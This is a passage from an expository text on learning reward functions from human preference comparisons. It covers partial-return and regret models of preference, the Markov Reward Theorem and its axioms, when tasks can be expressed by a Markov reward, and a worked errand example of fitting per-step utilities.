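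Adding more trajectories can make the result worse. If the evaluator also ranks outcomes worth 8 and 7, the outcome worth 6 falls to fourth of five. By the same symmetry, the third outcome now scores 0, so the outcome worth 6 scores below 0. The best and worst outcomes still average 0, so the agent prefers the gamble. The learned utility of the outcome worth 6 depends on which other outcomes are in the data, so it fell even though the gamble and the evaluator's view of it stayed the same.

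### Comparing lotteries

The evaluator can reveal the missing scale by comparing lotteries. Suppose the evaluator must choose between the 6 for certain and a gamble that yields the 10 with probability p and the 0 otherwise. They choose the 6 at p = 50%, the gamble at 75% and 62.5%, and the 6 again at 56.25%. If these four answers are error-free, the evaluator is indifferent at some p between 56.25% and 62.5%. Each further question halves this interval, which closes in on 60%, so the middle outcome lies six tenths of the way from worst to best.

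However, comparing lotteries is harder than comparing two outcomes. The evaluator has to reason about probabilities, or watch enough runs of each policy to get a sense of them.

### Partial return and regret

An evaluator who watches a recording might judge the agent's choices rather than the outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes an alternative to the usual model of human preference based on this idea. It considers segments, which are trajectories that cover only part of an episode, because evaluators often see short clips.

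The usual account assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return R(τ) is the sum of the true rewards in the segment, and

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = logistic(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The rival account uses the segment's regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

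regret(τ) = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + …

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = logistic(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)).

Each bracket is the amount the agent gave up by taking that action, so it is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual account predicts that people will prefer each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

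If nothing happens by chance, the sum simplifies to

regret(τ) = V\*(s₀) − [R(τ) + V\*(sₙ)],

where sₙ is the segment's last state. Regret therefore counts the prospects at the end of the clip as well as the rewards within it. When both trajectories start in the same state and run until the episode ends, there are no prospects left to count, and the two accounts make the same predictions. In the errand example it makes no difference which one is right.

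The difference is larger when outcomes are random. In the choice between the sure 6 and the even gamble, V\* is 6 and the gamble's expected return is 5, so every clip of the gamble has a regret of 1, whether it yields 10 or 0. An evaluator who judges by regret therefore prefers a clip of the safe choice even to a clip in which the gamble yielded 10.

This is why regret can reveal the optimal policy even when the answers contain no mistakes. The paper calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers from it, covering every pair of segments of a given length, always determine the true reward's optimal policies. Regret meets this definition because a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the optimal segments rank highest. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, which determines the optimal policies. Any learned reward that reproduces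 the answers ranks the same segments highest and therefore has the same optimal policies.

Comparisons of partial returns can fail to identify the optimal policy in several ways. In the paper's first counterexample, a safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, error-free comparisons of partial returns rank the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

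The problem can also arise when nothing is random, if the segments are too short. Suppose an agent can leave a building in one step with reward −2 or take a longer route of two steps. It should take the longer route if each step there has reward −0.5, but not if each has reward −1.5. In both cases, an evaluator who compares single steps without error ranks every step of the longer route above the quick exit.

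Even when errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, because it adds the same amount to both segments. In a task that ends at a goal, such a constant can reverse the optimal policy, as in the earlier example. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in their exact result for fragments by allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Under partial return, comparisons of single-step segments also can't determine the discount factor.

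The positive result for regret requires the evaluator to know which actions are optimal in every state. This is a lot to require for a hard task, where the developer hoped to learn those actions from training.

An experiment tested which account describes people better. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After people who had misunderstood the task were removed, the dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

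They scored each model on held-out answers by averaging −log of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Neither model predicts individual answers well, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, so the prospects at the end of a segment mattered separately from the rewards within it.

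Both models were also used to train policies on these answers. With roughly 180 or more comparisons, both always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Part of the data was collected specifically to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random behaviour without it. The game was also designed to make bad behaviour easy to spot but the best move hard to work out from most squares, so the regret model did better even though participants often couldn't judge regret exactly. The main limitation is that the experiment used a single small grid and taught participants the true reward beforehand.

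### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most preference-based methods assume partial return, so it matters what happens if people actually judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the learned function then approximates something other than the reward. The optimal advantage of an action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is its regret with the sign reversed. The regret model can therefore be written as

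P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = logistic(sum of A\* over τ₁ − sum of A\* over τ₂).

This is the partial-return formula with A\* in place of the reward, so a learner that fits a per-step utility by the usual method will approach A\* as it gets more data, even though its developer believes it is learning the reward.

If the learner finds A\* exactly, the mistake does not change the optimal policies, whatever the discount factor. Optimal actions score 0 in every state and all others score less, so no trajectory can total more than 0, and an agent gets 0 only by always choosing optimal actions. This is the potential shaping described earlier, with each state's optimal value as its potential. Using A\* as the reward can even speed up training, because the immediate score already shows which action is best.

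A learned approximation is safe to maximise when the right actions score highest in each state and that highest score is 0 in every state. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't guarantee that the highest score is 0, because they don't determine the constant added to every score. Without discounting, the consequences depend on loops, paths that return to their starting state. If the scores around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can go round it forever and never finish the task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will end the episode, even when it ought to carry on.

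Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences generated by regret. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. Across 1,080 runs, the two performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

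Taking the highest-scoring action is simpler and avoids the problem with loops, but it is right only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the scores are rewards, and the agent ignores everything after its next step. Subtracting each state's highest score, so that the maximum becomes 0, carries the same risk. Knox and colleagues instead suggest adding steps with zero reward after the end of an episode, so that segments can run past it. This doesn't require the developer to assume either account, and in their experiments it moved the highest scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

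The same question affects how to interpret the fine-tuning of language models. Developers often fit a score to comparisons of single responses, then train the model to maximise the score of each response, ignoring later turns of the conversation. The training code is the same however evaluators judge, but this approach is short-sighted if they judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, the score already takes later turns into account, so the best response at each turn is also the best for the whole conversation.

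### Changing how people judge

People may not have a fixed way of judging segments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants towards judging by partial return or by regret, without changing the reward the participants had learned. In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each display moved answers towards the corresponding preference model. Developers can't normally show these numbers, because calculating either one requires the true reward.

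Training people is more practical. With 10 participants in each group, teaching people either rule made their answers fit that rule better. Answers from people trained on regret also produced near-optimal policies more often than answers from the untrained group, but training on partial return did not have this effect. When participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The authors suspect that calculating regret and learning a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some settings.

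The study also separates regret from the change in expected return, R(τ) + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀). In the delivery experiment, which involved no chance, this change equals regret with the sign reversed, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two. They differ when chance is involved, because good luck raises the change in expected return. In the choice between a sure 6 and an even gamble, a clip of the safe choice scores 0, a winning gamble scores 4 and a losing one scores −6. Error-free answers based on these scores again reveal only how the outcomes rank, so a developer who wants to learn about risk has to get evaluators to judge decisions rather than outcomes.

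### Beliefs about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. Evaluators may not expect that. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy in the formula with the policy π that the evaluator believes the agent will follow:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = logistic(sum of A^π over τ₁ − sum of A^π over τ₂).

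Here A^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following π, minus the expected return from following π throughout. The full version also includes discounting and a factor for how error-prone the evaluator is.

In the paper's main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the short road is worth 5 more than the long one if the car stays on it, and 95 less if it goes over the edge. An evaluator should then prefer the short road only if they think the chance of a fall is below 5%. An evaluator who prefers the inland road may therefore doubt the car's driving, or may care little about saving time. A learner that assumes the evaluator expects perfect driving will infer that they care little about saving time, and may train a car that can drive the short road safely to take the long one.

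Dandekar and colleagues call a belief ideal if the preferences it yields lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs can produce. If the evaluator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, or 20δ when γ = 0.95. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that has a separate entry for each state and is consistent with every comparison. It doesn't cover neural networks, in which a wrong answer about one state can change behaviour in others.

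In one experiment, agents trained in a 7 × 7 grid with dangerous cliff squares and took a random action some of the time. Artificial evaluators assumed different rates of random action when they compared trajectories. The table gives the average return of the trained agent.

| Agent's actual rate of random actions | Evaluator assumes no random actions | Evaluator assumes the correct rate |
|---|---|---|
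| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs helped the two clumsiest agents, which otherwise learned to walk too close to the cliff. At 10%, however, the evaluator did better by assuming perfect control than by holding the correct belief.

A study tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, some watched it swerve and crash, and some watched no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car, in which one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Of the 259 participants, the analysis included 46 from each group, and only the answers in which they reported extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving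 (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video.

The paper recommends telling evaluators about the agent's known limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour before they compare any trajectories. The recordings have to be representative, because leaving out the agent's failures would encourage evaluators to prefer behaviour it can't carry out safely.

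## When can a Markov reward express preferences over trajectories?

Even if the learner knew the evaluator's utility for every trajectory, including the relative sizes of the gaps, it would still have to express that utility in a form that reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise. For most methods, that form is a per-step utility. Some preferences can't be expressed this way, and the errand example is one of the smallest cases.

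### Why the two errands don't fit

Each errand has its own state, so a per-step utility consists of four scores. Let u₁(A) and u₁(B) be the scores for doing the first errand at A or at B, and u₂(A) and u₂(B) the scores for the second. Then

U(AB) + U(BA) = u₁(A) + u₂(B) + u₁(B) + u₂(A) = U(AA) + U(BB),

because both pairs of trajectories use each of the four scores once. Now suppose that AB and BA are both optimal, each with utility M. AA and BB must then add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any per-step utility that makes AB and BA optimal therefore makes all four trajectories optimal. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies u₂ by γ on both sides of the equation.

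A per-step utility can make AB alone optimal. If the agent gets 1 point for doing the first errand at A and 1 for doing the second at B, then AB scores 2, AA and BB each score 1, and BA scores 0. This meets the one-way condition described earlier. But BA, the evaluator's other favourite, comes last, as it must under any scores that make AB alone optimal. The equation gives U(BA) = U(AA) − [U(AB) − U(BB)], so BA scores below AA by the same margin that AB scores above BB.

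### The Markov Reward Theorem

The errands example fails because the value of the second step depends on the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the general condition that rules out such dependence. The paper is about the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

The paper starts from preferences between lotteries over trajectories of any finite length, including zero, without reference to a particular environment. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they have a utility u, and a reward trivially exists, because each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the trajectory so far. Computing that reward can require remembering the entire past. For the reward to be Markov, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom.

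The new axiom concerns the sizes of gaps, which an evaluator can express by comparing lotteries. Suppose they prefer A to B by α times as much as they prefer C to D, so that u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)]. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α gives

[u(A) + αu(D)] / (1 + α) = [u(B) + αu(C)] / (1 + α).

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery. One lottery yields A with probability 1/(1 + α) and D otherwise. The other yields B with the same probability and C otherwise. The evaluator is indifferent between the two lotteries.

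Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery in which the agent takes step t and then continues as in A. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the evaluator is indifferent between

(1/(1 + γ(t))) (t·A) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))) B

and

(1/(1 + γ(t))) (t·B) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))) A.

In terms of utility, this means

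u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference in their value, but can't increase or reverse it, and the factor by which it shrinks depends only on that step. When γ(t) = 1, the axiom means that if a coin flip will decide whether the agent has a good day or a bad one, the evaluator doesn't care which of the two would begin with an extra hour's wait.

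The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that the utility defined by

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty trajectory,

ranks lotteries by expected utility in the evaluator's order. Here h is any trajectory that follows the step t.

To derive the recursion from the axiom, we set the utility of the empty trajectory to 0, which we can do because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves an additive constant free. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. If A is the trajectory h and B is the empty trajectory, the axiom becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the recursion. Conversely, if the recursion holds, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and gives the axiom's equation.

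Applied to three steps, the recursion gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

If γ(t) = 1 at every step, this is the undiscounted per-step utility that most preference-based methods fit. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and γ(t) = 0 marks the end of an episode, since nothing afterwards counts. The evaluator's preferences determine which case applies, so a designer who picks a discount factor for convenience may change the goal.

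The reward is unique up to a positive factor, which rules out potential shaping, because the evaluator's preferences also cover unfinished trajectories. Shaping would change the utility of an unfinished trajectory by the potential of the state where it stops. Comparisons of fragments of every length rule out shaping for the same reason.

The paper also describes how to find r and γ. For each step t, the designer considers two trajectories, t alone and t followed by itself. For each trajectory, the designer finds the gamble between the best and worst of all these trajectories that the evaluator considers equally good. By the recursion, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1 whenever r(t) is not zero. For n kinds of step, the procedure takes on the order of n log n operations. It assumes, without testing, that the preferences satisfy the axioms.

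The evaluator's preferences in the errand example violate the axiom. After a first errand at A, the evaluator values finishing at B 1 point more than finishing at A, so the axiom requires a second errand at B to be worth more than one at A when considered alone. After a first errand at B, the evaluator values finishing at B 1 point less, so the axiom requires the opposite. A discount of 1 after A and −1 after B would fit both differences, but the axiom doesn't allow negative discounts.

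### Earlier axioms

The theorem builds on two earlier attempts to derive rewards from preferences. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether a fixed discount factor can fit every reasonable set of preferences. In the main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to seven possible routes, none of them obviously irrational, and shows that no reward on the three states with a fixed discount factor below 1 reproduces them all. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit five of the routes imply utilities of −30 and −20 for the other two, which puts them in the wrong order, and the same happens with every other discount factor.

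With a fixed discount factor, every step scales the difference in utility between any two futures by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator cares half as much about a parcel once another courier has taken it over. The handover step then has a discount of 0.5, and every other step has a discount of 1. These preferences satisfy the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, but no fixed γ can represent them.

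Pitis starts from preferences over prospects, each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from there, rather than preferences over trajectories. A finished trajectory has already resolved the risks the agent took, so it is unclear whether to judge it by what happened or by what could have happened. Partial return and regret differ in the same way. The paper adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. First, the evaluator must be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour. Second, their ranking of plans must be the same just before an action as just after it, while the result of the action is still unknown. Third, they must be mildly impatient about the distant future. Together, the seven axioms yield a discount that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

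Another of Pitis's results may matter more to a user who needs only the right optimal policy. Even when no fixed discount factor fits the preferences, exactly one Markov decision process with a given fixed γ below 1 has optimal values equal to the true utility of the optimal policy. One can build it using the earlier method for adjusting the reward to compensate for a change of discount factor, with each action's true discount as the old factor and γ as the new one. This again requires solving the original problem first, and suboptimal policies may get the wrong values.

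The second forerunner is a 2022 paper by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who proposed axioms for preferences over trajectories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves how two of these relate to its own axioms. Their Memoryless axiom requires the evaluator to prefer A to B exactly when they prefer t·A to t·B. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it gives the same recursion, except that γ(t) can be any positive number. This is because u(A) and u(t·A) rank all lotteries identically, so u(t·A) must be a positive affine transformation of u(A). That means u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A) for some constants r(t) and γ(t).

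A Markov reward therefore exists as long as no opening changes which of two lotteries over continuations the evaluator prefers. The evaluator doesn't have to measure gaps. Developers can check part of this condition by asking evaluators to compare the same two continuations after different openings. In the errand example, two such comparisons reveal a violation, because the evaluator prefers B after A (AB over AA) but A after B (BA over BB). Consistent answers about single trajectories don't prove that a Markov reward exists, because the axiom also covers lotteries.

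The second axiom, Additivity, corresponds to γ(t) = 1 for every step. It requires the evaluator's preferences to stay the same when a trajectory's opening changes, even if that trajectory is only one possible result of a larger lottery. The parcel example violates this because handing over the parcel halves the importance of the delivery compared with everything else in the lottery, although it doesn't change which delivery the evaluator prefers. A method that fits an undiscounted per-step utility assumes Additivity.

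### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues begin with a known environment with finitely many states and actions. They ask whether any Markov reward on those states can produce what a designer wants, and define three kinds of task.

- A set of acceptable policies.
- A partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a given length.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The third kind is closest to preference-based learning, and its counterexample has the same structure as the errands example, with two good trajectories that together use the same steps as two bad ones. They also show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor would not make this pattern expressible.

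A reward can single out a set of policies in two ways. It can give all acceptable policies the same, highest value, or it can give every acceptable policy a higher value than every other policy. The second standard is easier to meet. Suppose the only unacceptable result is doing both errands at B. If AA, AB and BA all had the same utility, the equation above would give BB that utility too. But a reward of 1 point for each visit to A gives AA a utility of 2, AB and BA a utility of 1, and BB a utility of 0, so the unacceptable trajectory has the lowest utility. This looser standard doesn't help when AB and BA are the acceptable trajectories, because they can't both have higher utility than AA and BB if the two pairs have equal totals.

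The paper illustrates two sets of policies that no Markov reward can express, each with two states and two actions. In the first, the designer accepts only the policy that takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. But an agent that takes the second action in the left state never reaches the right state, so its choice there can't affect its return. The second is the case mentioned earlier, with two acceptable policies that take different actions in the two states. A more concrete example of the same kind is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state records only the robot's position, so a Markov reward can't depend on which way it has been moving.

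### A test for expressibility

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. Once the algorithm has computed ρ for each policy, each requirement on the returns becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve the system.

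Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm searches for a reward that gives them all equal returns. The reward must also give a return at least ε lower to every policy in the fringe, which is the set of unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in a single state. The algorithm maximizes ε, and a suitable reward exists exactly when the maximum is positive.

Checking only the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, improving an acceptable policy this way would eventually lead to a policy on the fringe. That can't happen because fringe policies have lower returns, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. Improving any unacceptable policy must therefore lead into the acceptable set, and the last unacceptable policy along the way is on the fringe. The original policy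 is no better than that fringe policy.

In the errand example, the fringe consists of AA and BB. The program requires U(AB) = U(BA), and both AA and BB must score at least ε less. Adding these two inequalities gives U(AA) + U(BB) ≤ 2U(AB) − 2ε. But the left side equals U(AB) + U(BA), which is 2U(AB), so ε can't be positive and the algorithm reports failure. If only AB is acceptable, the fringe is the same, but the program no longer requires U(AB) = U(BA), and the algorithm finds a reward.

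The algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided the rewards can take infinitely many values. If they can take only a few, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### More than one environment

A designer who expects the agent to work in several known environments can combine the requirements from each into one linear program. But a task that is expressible in each environment may have no reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the agent moves at random from a starting state to s₁ or s₂. In both, the acceptable policies take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state, so an acceptable policy ends up staying in s₁, and a reward for being in s₁ works.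 In the second, the effects are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in s₂ and a reward for being in s₂ works. No reward that depends only on the state works in both environments.

Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, though they suspect that similar examples exist for other Markov rewards. A per-step utility solves this particular problem by giving 1 point for a₁ in s₁, 1 point for a₂ in s₂ and nothing otherwise.

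Per-step utilities also can't express some orderings of policies if the same utility must work in more than one environment. Suppose an agent enters one of three rooms at random and takes either a right or a wrong action. The designer ranks a policy that is right only in room 1 above one that is right only in room 2, and that above one that is right only in room 3. The designer also ranks a policy that is right in both rooms 2 and 3 above one that is right only in room 1. If the rooms are equally likely, scores of 3, 2.5 and 2 for the right actions produce this ordering. If the agent enters room 1 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, scores of 0.2, 1 and 0.9 produce it. No single set of scores works in both environments, because the first requires room 1 to have the highest score, while the second requires it to score less than an eighth of the other two combined.

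### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues ran their test on random sets of acceptable policies to see whether inexpressible tasks arise only in contrived cases. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, and drew 200 random sets for each data point. By default, each environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies.

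In nearly all settings, a reward could not express some of the sets. The proportion it could express fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became more different from one another. The looser standard, which doesn't require acceptable policies to have equal returns, was easier to meet. The authors warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The sets were also random rather than chosen to serve a purpose, so the results are weak evidence about how often a reward can't express people's goals.

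In a second experiment, they used the algorithm to design a reward for the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the designed reward soon learned one of them. An agent trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire never matched them perfectly, because that reward has different optimal policies. The designed reward worked well partly because it was built from the acceptable policies, which a developer who learns from comparisons doesn't have.

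### Goals about behaviour and goals about outcomes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which Abel and Dabney from the earlier paper also co-wrote, attributes some of these failures to defining a goal as a set of policies. It instead defines goals as preferences over what happens, and compares policies only by the trajectories they produce. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce identical trajectories, so an evaluator can't prefer one to the other.

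This is a good answer to the first kind of counterexample, at least for preference-based learning, since no comparison of trajectories could reveal such a preference. The counterexample also depends on the definition of an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate use a stricter definition that also covers states the policy never visits. Under that definition, the policy the designer wanted is the only optimal one for a reward that favours the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state.

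This reply does not resolve the errand pattern, because AB and AA are different trajectories and the evaluator clearly prefers one to the other. According to the paper, a Markov reward cannot express such preferences because they violate temporal γ-indifference. That does not show the preferences are unreasonable, since wanting to visit each place once is as coherent a goal as wanting to visit A twice.

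Another example in the paper rules out even the partial solution of making one good trajectory optimal. A coin flip first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses an action that gives 0 or 1. The evaluator judges policies by their average total minus c times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of whatever the coin gave always totals 1, so the variance is 0. The second policy is best if c is greater than 2.

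If the state doesn't record the coin flip, no Markov reward has this policy as its only optimum, because every Markov reward has an optimal policy that ignores the coin. In the errands example, a utility could lead the agent to A and then to B because the agent controlled the first step. Here the first step is left to chance, and the agent has to respond differently to each result. The same problem would arise if a coin flip decided where the agent ran its first errand. The paper's remedy is to add the missing information to the state.

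*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes this failure to the fifth axiom, but a variance penalty also violates independence. When c is above 2, the evaluator prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. Independence requires the opposite preference, because the evaluator prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, and the gamble differs from the certain 1 only by replacing a 50% chance of 1 with a 50% chance of 2.

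### Optimal policies without a reward

An optimal policy may exist even if no reward expresses the evaluator's preferences. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) work out when one does. They consider tasks with finitely many steps, actions and observations, in which both the environment and the policy can depend on the entire history. They call a policy optimal if, from every point the agent could reach, the evaluator doesn't prefer any other policy's lottery over trajectories to the one this policy produces.

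Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that such a policy exists. The paper's counterexample uses an artificial ranking, but a cap on average cost has the same effect. Suppose the evaluator wants the highest average reward with an average cost of at most 1. The agent flips a coin. On tails nothing happens, and on heads it chooses between a modest option, with reward 1 and no cost, and an ambitious one, with reward 10 and cost 2. Before the flip, the best plan is to take the ambitious option on heads, which has an average reward of 5 and an average cost of exactly 1. After the coin lands heads, that plan costs 2, which exceeds the cap. No policy is best both before and after the flip, so by this definition no policy is optimal.

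The missing condition is one half of the independence axiom, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the mixture with B must be at least as good as the mixture with A. If preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, a deterministic optimal policy always exists. We can construct it by choosing the best action after each possible history at the last step, then doing the same for the step before, and so on. By consistency, improving one branch of a lottery never makes the whole lottery worse, so the best choices at later steps remain best when the agent plans earlier ones.

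This condition allows preferences that no reward can express, even one that depends on the whole history. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator ranks every lottery with some chance of disaster below every lottery with none, and ranks the risky ones only by how likely disaster is. The evaluator can then prefer one safe outcome to another but be indifferent between them once each is mixed with the same chance of disaster. These preferences satisfy consistency but violate the full independence axiom.

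In another, the evaluator uses a second criterion only to break ties on the first. The cancer-treatment example has this structure if the evaluator minimises the chance of death and compares side effects only when that chance is equal. Such preferences violate continuity, as explained earlier, but an optimal treatment plan still exists.

A Markov reward can yield the optimal policy for a preference it fails to express. With a utility of −1,000 for death, the agent in the earlier example accepted up to about 0.4% more risk for milder side effects. If the available treatments that differ in risk all differ by at least 1%, the agent can never make that trade, and it chooses exactly as the evaluator would. A task of the kind that Colaço Carr and colleagues study has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty always yields the optimal policy for a tie-breaking preference.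 The penalty has to be larger when the differences in risk are smaller, so a utility that works in one hospital might fail in another.

### Fitting a per-step utility to the errands

Someone learning a utility from comparisons may not know in advance that no per-step utility fits them. Suppose they fit one to the errand example with the Bradley–Terry model, using comparisons of AB and BA with AA and BB, and the evaluator always picks the better trajectory. Let x = u₁(A) − u₁(B) be the advantage of going to A first and y = u₂(B) − u₂(A) be the advantage of going to B second.

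| Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory | Difference in learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| AB | AA | y |
| AB | BB | x |
| BA | AA | −x |
| BA | BB | −y |

Positive values of x and y explain the first two answers, and negative values explain the last two. If all four comparisons appear equally often, the best fit is x = y = 0. The learned utility is then constant, so every policy is optimal under it, even though the evaluator made no mistakes.

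Now suppose that AB appears in three times as many comparisons as BA, split evenly between AA and BB in both cases. The part of the loss that depends on x is proportional to 3ℓ(x) + ℓ(−x), where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss, as before. It is smallest at x = log 3, or about 1.10, and the same goes for y. Setting the utility of BA to 0 gives:

| | AB | AA | BB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
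| Learned utility | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The optimal trajectory is correct only because of the comparisons the learner happened to collect. If BA had appeared three times as often as AB, BA would rank highest and AB lowest. In practice, the agent's behaviour largely determines these proportions.

The fitted model gets every comparison with AB right and every comparison with BA wrong, so it predicts 75% of the answers. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the evaluator errs a quarter of the time. Collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't change the fit. A more realistic evaluator wouldn't remove the problem either. If the evaluator's answers followed the Bradley–Terry model with the true utilities, the learned values would approach 0.94 for AB, 0.47 for AA and BB, and 0 for BA.

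With a KL penalty, the wrong scores affect the agent's behavior even when AB is available. Suppose the reference policy chooses A and B with equal probability on each errand, and λ = 1. An agent trained on the utilities in the table produces AB about 56% of the time, AA and BB about 19% each, and BA about 6%. It visits both places 62.5% of the time, up from 50% before training.

If an exact fit is impossible, the learner can look for an approximation that leads to a good policy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) develops an efficient algorithm that approximates a utility with Markov rewards, and measures the error by how suboptimal the resulting policy is. In the errand example, a less accurate approximation leads to a better policy. A constant utility of 0.5 is within 0.5 of every true value, which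 is the best any per-step utility can do, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid AA. Utilities of 0.6 for AB, 0.5 for AA and BB, and 0.4 for BA are off by as much as 0.6, yet they make AB the only optimal trajectory.

Both that approximation and the fitted utility give the right behaviour only if the agent can go to A first. Suppose a road closure forces it to run the first errand at B. It can then run the second at A (BA), which the evaluator values at 1, or at B again (BB), which the evaluator values at 0. The fitted utility assigns 0 to BA and 1.10 to BB, so the agent runs both errands at B.

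## How much memory do the utility and the policy need?

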